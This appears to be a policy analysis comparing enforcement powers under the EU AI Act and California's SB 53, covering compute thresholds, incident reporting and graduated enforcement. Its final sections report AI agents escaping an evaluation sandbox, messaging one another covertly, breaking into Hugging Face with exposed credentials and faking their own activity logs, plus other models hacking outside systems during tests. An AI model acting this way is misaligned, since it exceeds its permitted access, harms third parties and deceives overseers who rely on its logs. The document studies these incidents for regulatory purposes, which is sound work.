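# Graduated enforcement powers over general-purpose AI under the EU AI Act and California's SB 53

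## The two laws and the idea of a graduated response

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 both place safety duties on companies that develop the most capable AI models. The Act, a European Union regulation in force since August 2024, covers many kinds of AI, from hiring software to medical devices, and one of its chapters deals with general-purpose models. SB 53, a much shorter state law in force since January 2026, covers only frontier developers. Under both laws, a developer's duties depend on evidence of risk, but the laws differ in what a public authority can do with that evidence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can require a developer to reduce a risk or take a model off the market, while California's officials can read reports and sue for a penalty under SB 53.

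### The EU AI Act and its enforcer

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. According to the European Commission's published answers on the Act, a model becomes an AI system once someone adds components such as a user interface. The company that develops the model and places it on the EU market is its provider. Every provider must produce certain documents, including a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk, the most capable class, must also test their models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Computing power is the main test for whether a model belongs to that class.

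The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. A scientific panel advises the Office and can send it a "qualified alert" about a model that seems to belong in the most capable class. National authorities have a smaller role and can ask the Office to request information on their behalf. The Office's staff is not large. A Commission official put it at 145 people in six teams, with 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget.

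The duties began on 2 August 2025 and the powers to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission treats all versions that one provider derives from the same large pre-training run as a single model, so this grace period may also cover a release that a company markets as new in 2026.

The EU amended the Act days before the powers began. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and left the Commission's powers over general-purpose models unchanged. Under the new text, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Office is the sole enforcer for most systems whose maker also develops the underlying model,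 such as a developer's own chatbot, and it can inspect those companies' premises. The Office can now act against the same company over its models or its systems, under different rules for each.

The Commission plans to start with talks rather than its heaviest powers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as a first tool of choice. The AI Office held these talks throughout the first year and expects to intensify them. They are less formal than the structured dialogue under Article 93, which the Office may open before it requests a specific measure. If talks are not enough, the Commission can demand information, test a model, require mitigations, impose fines, or require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

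### The Code of Practice

Most large providers deal with the AI Office on the basis of the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that turns the Act's general duties into concrete measures. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting and worked through more than 1,600 written submissions, according to the European Commission. The Code came out on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, while the third, on safety and security, is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

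Signing the Code does not exempt a company from the Act, as Kroet (2025) noted when the first 26 or so companies signed. It gives providers a way to show that they comply, and the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has not signed. Signatories also sit on an AI Office task force that first met at the end of January 2026, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice*.

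Signing the Code affects how the Commission supervises a company. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they adhere to the Code. A company that has not signed must explain its own measures, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, even before anyone has found anything wrong with a model, because the AI Office understands less about how it complies, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A signatory can withdraw at any time, and one that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit of signing for that chapter.

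### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a more demanding bill, SB 1047. SB 53's duties have applied since 1 January 2026. The law covers only "foundation models" above a computing threshold higher than the EU's, and it defines the term much as the EU defines general-purpose models.

SB 53 also covers a narrower range of risks. Systemic risk under the EU AI Act extends to public health, fundamental rights and society at large. SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon,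 committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

A large frontier developer must publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, a document that sets out how it handles catastrophic risk. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models inside the company.

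Under SB 53, Cal OES, the state's emergency services office, receives developers' incident reports and the summaries on internal use. It reviews the incident reports and may pass them on to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. Only the Attorney General can go to court for a civil penalty. The first public reports, with anonymised information on incidents and whistleblowers' disclosures, are due in January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026). From the same date, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, though only the legislature can change them. The law gives none of these bodies the power to demand documents, test a model or order a mitigation.

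### The evidence dilemma

The case for a law built around reporting rests on how little anyone knows in advance. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that an early response may entrench ineffective policies, while a late one may leave society exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later policy. Companies hold much of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and to disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies then verify the claims. (Two of the report's writers have since moved to interested parties, one to Cal OES and one to Anthropic.)

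Verification is the weaker half of that bargain. Cal OES can compare what companies send with what employees and the public report, but SB 53 gives it no power to check for itself. The Carnegie paper acknowledges that California still has to strengthen its evaluation capacity and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

Regulators can also soften the dilemma by acting in small steps. Much of the danger in acting early comes from rules that are hard to undo, and much of that in waiting comes from a first measure that arrives too late. A light measure that the regulator can revise within weeks reduces both risks. This is the appeal of a graduated response, a set of measures that become stricter as evidence of risk grows and can be relaxed when that evidence weakens. It will not help with every harm, because some harms arrive all at once and a long series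 of steps takes time.

### The enforcement pyramid

Graduated enforcement is much older than AI policy. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) wanted to settle a dispute between those who thought firms obey only under threat of punishment and those who thought persuasion works better. Their answer starts from the political scientist John Scholz's model of regulation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side can gain by cheating on a cooperative partner, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. Scholz found that the regulator's most promising strategy was tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first, punishing the firm when it cheats, and forgiving it when it returns to compliance.

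Braithwaite's fieldwork in nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies led to the same advice. Managers sometimes cared about money and sometimes about doing the right thing. Regulators who start with punishment insult responsible managers and provoke organised resistance, while those who only persuade get exploited. The book cites Chester Bowles's estimate, based on experience with American price controls in the Second World War, that about 20% of firms would comply with any rule and 5% would try to evade it. He thought the remaining 75% would probably comply too, provided the threat to the 5% was credible.

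The enforcement pyramid turns this into a sequence. Most of the regulator's work happens at the base, through persuasion. A firm that refuses to comply faces a warning letter, then civil fines, then criminal prosecution, then a temporary shutdown or licence suspension, and finally permanent loss of its licence. When the firm cooperates, the regulator moves back down the pyramid, a point Braithwaite (2007) repeats in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*.

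Much of the pyramid's effect comes from the intermediate penalties. An agency that can punish a television station only by taking it off the air will almost never do so, because the sanction is out of proportion to an ordinary breach, and the stations know this. Very severe laws can therefore produce weak regulation. Intermediate penalties also give the agency a way to deal with firms that would rather stall and bargain than comply, since it can respond to each delay with the next penalty.

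Ayres and Braithwaite also want a high peak, because they think a severe last resort keeps most cases at the bottom. Their evidence is thin. A study of 96 Australian agencies found a group that hardly ever used their enormous powers, but the data could not show whether those agencies achieved more than others.

The EU has most of the layers, from dialogue to removal from the market, but it is less certain that companies believe it would use the upper ones. Before August 2026, a group of researchers and civil-society organisations urged the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". One of them, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Meanwhile, President Trump had threatened the EU over an €890 million fine on Google under a different law. If a sanction provokes threats like that, firms can reasonably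 doubt that the EU will impose it.

SB 53 looks more like what Ayres and Braithwaite call enforced self-regulation, in which firms write their own rules, a public body ratifies them, and the state steps in when a firm fails to enforce them. But SB 53 omits the ratification, and its enforcement pyramid is very low. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to owe it.

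### Conduct and risk

Under the pyramid, a regulator escalates when a firm refuses to comply, whereas an evidence-based response escalates according to risk. *Really responsive regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) lists the pyramid and risk-based regulation as separate approaches, and with AI models the two can lead to opposite responses. If a provider promptly and fully reports that its new model can get around the company's own monitoring, the pyramid favors persuasion because the provider has cooperated, yet the evidence may justify restricting the model that same week. If a provider withholds the documentation of a fairly harmless model, it may deserve a fine, but taking the model off the market would make hardly anyone safer.

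Neither a provider's conduct nor the risk its model poses is a sufficient basis for enforcement on its own. A provider has less reason to be candid if candour brings the same heavy measures as concealment. Refusal to share information is also sometimes evidence of risk, because a regulator that cannot see how a company manages a risk has grounds to worry more about it. It would probably be sensible to base fines on conduct and restrictions on risk, with the regulator giving some credit for cooperation when it applies them.

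Whether a particular step fits such an arrangement depends on the answers to five questions:

1. What evidence triggers it: a computing threshold, an incident, a test result, a breach of duty?
2. Who decides, and does that person or body depend on the developer for the facts?
3. How fast can the step take effect, compared with how fast the harm could spread?
4. How heavy is it, for the developer and for everyone who relies on the model?
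5. How does it end, and who has to show that it should?

The table lists the steps of the two laws side by side. Article numbers refer to the AI Act and section numbers to California's Business and Professions Code.

| Step | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding who is covered | The provider notifies the Commission, which can also designate a model itself (Articles 51 and 52) | Developers apply the definitions to themselves (section 22757.11); no agency designates them |
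| Receiving incident reports | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities (Article 55) | Cal OES (section 22757.13) |
| Asking for information | Commission (Article 91) | None; large frontier developers send summaries of internal-use risk unasked (section 22757.12) |
| Testing a model | Commission (Article 92) | None |
| Requiring mitigations | Commission, which can also make a provider's commitments binding (Article 93) | None; a large frontier developer must follow its own framework (section 22757.12) |
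| Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model | Commission (Article 93) | None |
| Punishing breaches | Commission: up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101) | Attorney General, through a court: up to $1 million per violation (section 22757.15) |
| Lifting a measure | The Commission can end a systemic-risk classification if the provider's evidence persuades it (Article 52) | None; SB 53 gives regulators no restriction on a model to lift |

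## Deciding which models and developers are covered

Both laws decide whom they cover mainly by training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. Training means repeatedly adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The EU's threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations with decimal numbers), and California's is ten times higher, at 10^26. Lawmakers use compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk, and researchers disagree about how well either proxy works.

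### Entering the EU's most capable class

A model can be classified as having systemic risk only if it first counts as general-purpose. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model generally does if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. However, a model may be too narrow to qualify despite exceeding that threshold, or general enough to qualify despite falling below it. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

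Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is classed as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, whatever its compute. The Commission's *Article 51* and *Article 52* give the current wording, including the July 2026 amendments.

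Providers must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after a model crosses the threshold or it becomes known that it will. The second condition can bring the notice forward by months. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, notes that companies plan such large purchases of computing carefully. It estimates that a developer would typically know that a model will cross the threshold one to three weeks before the final pre-training run, the long first phase of training, which takes two to six months. There is no trained model to assess at that stage, so the study recommends a fuller submission after training and another once the model is final, though Article 52 requires only one notification.

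A provider can argue in its notification that its model should not be in the class because the model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. Article 52 allows this only "exceptionally", and the provider has to substantiate the claim. It may argue, for instance, that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. That argument gets easier to make over time, because those capabilities are judged against the most advanced models. A model trained with just over 10^25 operations may be well behind the frontier by now.

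However, the duties apply from the moment the model meets the threshold, even while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, so a provider whose arguments are eventually accepted could still spend a long time complying.

Designation works without the provider's cooperation. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and it can designate one that should have been notified but wasn't. Here the Commission has to make the case, on the basis of the criteria in Annex XIII. Several of them, as Prighter's *Annex XIII* sets out, concern what went into the model:

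- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the data set
- the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as estimated cost, training time or energy use

Other criteria concern the model's capabilities and reach, including the types of input and output it handles, its results in capability evaluations, its access to tools and its number of users. The European Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models that underlie AI agents, which act on their surroundings as well as producing text. A provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

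Entry into the class brings four duties under Article 55, on top of those for every general-purpose model. The provider must:

1. evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, and conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model fail or misbehave;
2. assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
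3. keep a record of serious incidents and promptly tell the AI Office, and national authorities where relevant, what happened and what could correct it;
4. adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack and theft.

A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence is normally exempt from some of the EU AI Act's documentation requirements, but it loses that exemption if the model is classified as having systemic risk.

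Companies that adapt someone else's model mostly stay outside these rules. Under the guidelines, they become providers only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 3.6 x 10^25 operations, the threshold would be 1.2 x 10^25. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller and more specialised data set, typically takes less than 1% of pre-training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Hardly any fine-tuners will therefore come near the threshold, even if their changes remove a model's safeguards.

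### California's compute and revenue tests

SB 53 covers a foundation model if its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the developer's later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training a model intending to use that much compute, so it may have duties well before the model is finished. It doesn't have to notify anyone that it has passed the threshold, and no state agency can extend coverage to a model below it.

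Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk and publish a transparency report with each new model. For smaller companies this report is brief. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists items such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the developer.

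Under SB 53, only large frontier developers must have a frontier AI framework, publish risk assessments and provide summaries to Cal OES. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford compliance staff, but a poor guide to risk. An investor-funded laboratory with little revenue would have only the lighter duties, however capable its model, and so would a company whose sales rose sharply only this year. Counting affiliates' revenue does prevent a large group from avoiding the heavier duties by placing its model in a small subsidiary. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at $100 million, and lawmakers raised it to address opponents' concerns.

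### Two worked examples

Erben and colleagues recommend a simple formula for estimating training compute:

operations = 6 x parameters x training tokens

A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one. Running a token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter. Working backward to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more, for a total of about six.

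Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 x (4 x 10^11) x (1.5 x 10^13), or 3.6 x 10^25, operations. That is more than three times the EU's threshold and about a third of California's. For a model with 1 trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens, the estimate is 6 x 10^12 x (1.7 x 10^13), or 1.02 x 10^26, which exceeds both thresholds. In California, which duties apply then depends on the developer's revenue.

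| Parameters | Tokens | Estimated operations | Developer's revenue | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 x 10^25 | Any | Presumed to have high-impact capabilities | Not covered |
| 1 trillion | 17 trillion | 1.02 x 10^26 | $500 million or less | Presumed to have high-impact capabilities | Lighter duties |
| 1 trillion | 17 trillion | 1.02 x 10^26 | More than $500 million | Presumed to have high-impact capabilities | Heavier duties |

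These figures assume that the model uses all its parameters for every token, but many large models don't. In a "mixture of experts" model, each token passes through only part of the model, and only those active parameters count in the formula. The total parameter count alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model is covered. If the trillion-parameter model used 100 billion parameters at a time, the same training data would give 1.02 x 10^25 operations, which is barely above the EU's threshold and below California's by a factor of almost ten.

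The formula is also approximate. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which is close in size to the first example, it gives 3.8 x 10^25 operations, while a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 x 10^25. This difference of about 6% hardly matters for a model so far above the EU's threshold. But the trillion-parameter model exceeds California's threshold by only 2%, so its status could depend on the calculation method.

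Post-training, the phase in which developers refine a model after pre-training, can also determine whether a model is covered. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, devoted about 20% of the compute for its R1 model to this phase. At that share, a model pre-trained with 8.5 x 10^25 operations would finish at about 1.06 x 10^26 and come under SB 53.

### Compute as evidence of risk

The case for a compute threshold is largely practical. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute correlates with capability and risk, that a regulator can measure it early, and that outsiders can verify it. Compute also tracks spending, so a threshold mostly affects well-funded developers. Using capability tests to decide coverage requires a trained model, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) objects that such tests cannot account for every risk an advanced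 system might pose.

Training compute is harder to dispute than a test score, but it can still be disputed. It can be estimated from the model and its data, as in the examples above, or from the number of chips, how long they ran and how busy they were. The two estimates usually agree, and differ by at most a factor of two when analysts have to guess some of the inputs. Erben and colleagues propose requiring providers to report both, since a large gap would suggest an error or a false declaration. They also propose investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute.

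For now, regulators depend heavily on what developers tell them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders which objects that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations and asks the EU to build the capacity to check their compute figures. Cloud companies hold useful records of who used how many chips, but it is unclear whether the Act gives the Commission authority to obtain them. Independent verification is therefore possible in principle, but regulators cannot yet rely on it under either law.

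The more serious objection is that developers can gain capability without a matching increase in training compute. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the small model inherits much of the larger one's performance. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that this separates what a model can do from the size of the original training run. How well a compute threshold covers distilled models depends on whether the larger model's compute counts toward the smaller one's total. Erben and colleagues favour counting all compute that contributes directly to the deployed model's parameters unless there is a clear reason to exclude it, but they warn that any definition gives developers an incentive to design around it.

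Better algorithms have a similar effect. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a capability that requires 10^26 operations today would require fewer than 10^25 in a little over two years; at the fastest, in less than seven months. A new model could then match one that both laws cover today and still fall below both thresholds.

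Neither law's threshold counts the compute a model uses after training, when it answers questions. A model can use more compute at this stage to reason for longer, or to produce many answers and pick the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability which takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that uses this extra compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes a combined measure, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and compute at use. This would probably track capability better, but it would lose much of what makes training compute attractive to a regulator. A developer can't know before release how much compute its customers will use on each question, and the same model would score differently from one customer to the next.

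Defenders of thresholds accept much of this but argue that compute still identifies frontier models, because developers have tended to spend efficiency gains on larger training runs instead of cutting their budgets. Erben and colleagues concede that compute-based governance would fail if developers kept reusing the same base models and improved them through post-training that uses little compute. They saw no sign of that in 2025, though they say their recommendations would have been different a year earlier.

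Much of the disagreement is about what a threshold is for. A threshold meant to find the few models that might do something new should rise with the frontier, and it matters less that old capabilities take less and less compute to reach. A threshold meant to cover every model that could, say, help someone build a biological weapon has to fall as algorithms improve. It would then cover more and more models, and eventually small developers that no regulator could keep track of. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities fits the first aim because it compares models to the most advanced ones. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk describes fixed amounts of harm, which fits the second aim better, yet its compute threshold is higher than the EU's.

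Erben and colleagues choose the first aim and recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. They want it to cover roughly the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because the regulator can properly examine only a limited number. Their projections for the number of models above 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, too wide a range to give much indication of the likely workload. Under their proposal, the 400-billion-parameter model in the first example would leave the EU's class unless the Commission designated it.

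CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects instead that one-dimensional thresholds depart from the technological neutrality of the original AI Act. Ansari would keep compute as a first screen and add controls on how people use models. Commercial products already provide a technical basis for many of these controls. No one in this debate offers another single number that can be applied as early and as cheaply, and the strongest arguments for compute support using it as a filter.

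A training compute threshold works better as a filter in the EU than in California. A provider can contest the classification of a harmless model that crosses the EU's threshold, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that stays below it. Both corrections take up staff time. SB 53 has no equivalent, so a distilled model with dangerous capabilities that was trained with 10^25 operations would be outside the law until the legislature changed the definition.

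### Use of these powers so far

The EU's threshold was still 10^25 operations in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. The European Commission can change it through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that doesn't require reopening the whole Act, and says in its published answers that it might adjust the figure or introduce additional thresholds.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have designated any model based on its capabilities or published the list of models with systemic risk that Article 52 requires. Without the list, self-reporting is harder to check because researchers and competitors can't point out models that should be on it but aren't.

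Designation is the EU's main way to address the weaknesses of compute as a criterion, but the rules for using it are still underdeveloped. In October 2025, the European Commission (2025) released six studies on classification that the Joint Research Centre had commissioned, including one on how to identify high-impact capabilities and another on a model's reach. Four months later, Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported on an internal document in which the Commission had moved the designation criteria down its list of priorities for the year. The Commission can still designate a model under the current Annex XIII, but a provider that wants to know in advance whether a small, very capable model would qualify has little guidance beyond the annex.

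In California, the Department of Technology's first recommendations on the law's definitions are due by 1 January 2027. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but lawmakers replaced that power with the department's annual report.

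## Reporting incidents to the authorities

Once a law covers a developer, the authorities' next source of evidence is usually the developer's own incident reports. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's requirement took effect in January 2026. Under both the EU AI Act and SB 53, the developer has to recognise that an incident must be reported, and in most cases the duty applies only once the incident has caused harm.

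### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
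- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition covers indirect causes but only a narrow set of outcomes. A provider may therefore have to report a death that resulted from what a user did with a model's output. But if a model escapes its developer's control and does no serious damage, none of the four outcomes clearly applies.

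Infringements of fundamental rights are the hardest type of incident to define, because even one discriminatory chatbot answer could arguably count. The Commission has drafted guidance on the same definition for high-risk AI systems. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, only infringements that significantly interfere with EU Charter rights on a large scale count under the draft. The AI Office may well interpret the definition the same way for general-purpose models, but this guidance doesn't settle that question.

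The Act gives providers of general-purpose models no fixed number of days. The Code of Practice does, and its deadlines depend on the type of harm:

| What the incident led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights (its parameters) | 5 days |
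| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the provider's response. Until the incident is resolved, the provider sends an update at least every four weeks. The final report, due within 60 days of resolution, adds an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns the provider has noticed, such as near misses.

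The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*). Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

The Code sets deadlines for reporting cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention them. This probably matters little for companies that have signed the Code, because the Commission judges them by it. A company that hasn't signed, such as Meta, could argue that it has to report a breach only if the breach leads to one of the four outcomes in the Act's definition.

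### Critical safety incidents under SB 53

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI legislation, gives the four kinds of critical safety incident that a frontier developer must report to Cal OES:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or modifies or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
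3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it shows a material increase in catastrophic risk and doesn't happen in a test meant "to elicit this behavior".

Under SB 53, deception by a model is the only type of incident that can be reportable before anyone is harmed. The bill was broader until late amendments required death or bodily injury for incidents involving model weights or loss of control, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition of a reportable incident as California.

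The developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours.

A report to Cal OES needs only four items:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
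- a short and plain description
- whether it was associated with internal use of a model

The developer doesn't have to explain the cause or say what it is doing to prevent a repeat. It may amend its report if it learns more, but SB 53 doesn't require an update or a final report. Members of the public can report incidents through the same online portal, which Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes. Cal OES must review developers' reports and may review the public's. It can also designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict. A developer that opts into that rule and follows it satisfies California's reporting duty.

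The public will see very little of the incident reports because SB 53 exempts them from the California Public Records Act, which journalists and researchers could otherwise use to obtain them. Cal OES or the Attorney General must strongly consider any risk to trade secrets, public safety, national security or the developer's cybersecurity before passing a report to other parts of government.

Cal OES's yearly summaries, due from 1 January 2027, will be anonymised and aggregated. If only one or two incidents qualify in a year, the agency may struggle to say anything useful about them without identifying the company involved.

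### The Hugging Face breach

The first major test of both duties came in July 2026, when OpenAI was evaluating how well several of its models could hack. For the evaluation, it turned off safeguards that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks, and it ran them in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. AI agents running on the models got online anyway, inferred that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data sets, might hold the answers to the evaluation, and broke into its systems to get them.

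OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the main dates:

- **12 May:** During a training run, an agent leaves the first message for other agents in a place where they aren't supposed to communicate.
- **Late May:** An internal team notices some of this messaging and instances of forbidden internet access.
- **5 July:** After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident and closes some of the routes the agents had used. It later resumes its cybersecurity tests.
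- **8 July:** Agents regain internet access and start exchanging messages again.
- **10–12 July:** Agents find exposed Hugging Face credentials and use them to break into the company's systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face, which has detected the intrusion itself, discloses it without knowing who was behind it.
- **19–20 July:** A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity, and a day later OpenAI connects it to Hugging Face.
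- **21 July:** OpenAI discloses its role.

Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found the message board they used to communicate, and that 700 joined the attack. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform and a limited amount of private data. OpenAI (2026) updated its first disclosure to say that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. The breach did not affect OpenAI's customer data, and nobody was physically hurt.

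An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the intrusion. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, had a smaller part. They reproduced one of the exploits and copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public data set.

Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) reported that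 Meta had also confirmed a break-in by one of its models.

### Whether SB 53 required a report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee at its 10 August hearing on the breach that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Cal OES is the agency that receives the reports, but a court could disagree with its view. The Attorney General has announced his own investigation.

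Three of the four categories are easy to rule out. OpenAI lost control of its models in the ordinary sense of the phrase, but neither that nor any access to model weights caused death or bodily injury. The public accounts also describe no harm close to the scale in the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

The fourth category, on deception, is much less clear. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the breach may meet all of its conditions, but that each is open to dispute. A developer has to report only if the incident meets all of them.

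**The evaluation exclusion.** KQED reported that SB 53 "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion arguably doesn't apply, and the statute's wording supports them. It excludes only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. An example would be a test that gives a model the chance to switch off its monitoring and then checks whether it lies about doing so. OpenAI was instead testing whether models could exploit flaws in software that it had set as targets.

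The exclusion doesn't cover this case. OpenAI had isolated the hacking test because it didn't want the models to attack anything else, including its own infrastructure, so the test didn't invite them to defeat any security they encountered. Some of the relevant conduct also began in May, during training runs, when no evaluation was under way. If OpenAI had no duty to report the breach, it must be because of one of the other conditions.

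**Deceptive techniques.** In July, when little was known about the agents' behaviour, Arnold and Llerena pointed out that the models might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the models had tried to hide this. According to Mission Local, an August investigation by two nonprofit research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs.

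However, Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, summarises a talk that OpenAI staff gave in August and concludes that concealment wasn't the main problem. The agents apparently recognised in parts of their written reasoning that their actions were illegitimate, and OpenAI could have read this at the time if it had been monitoring the test for it. But a model can still use its logs to deceive even if its reasoning is frank. SB 53's condition is only that the model used deceptive techniques to subvert controls or monitoring, so faked logs probably meet it if they misled OpenAI about what the agents were doing.

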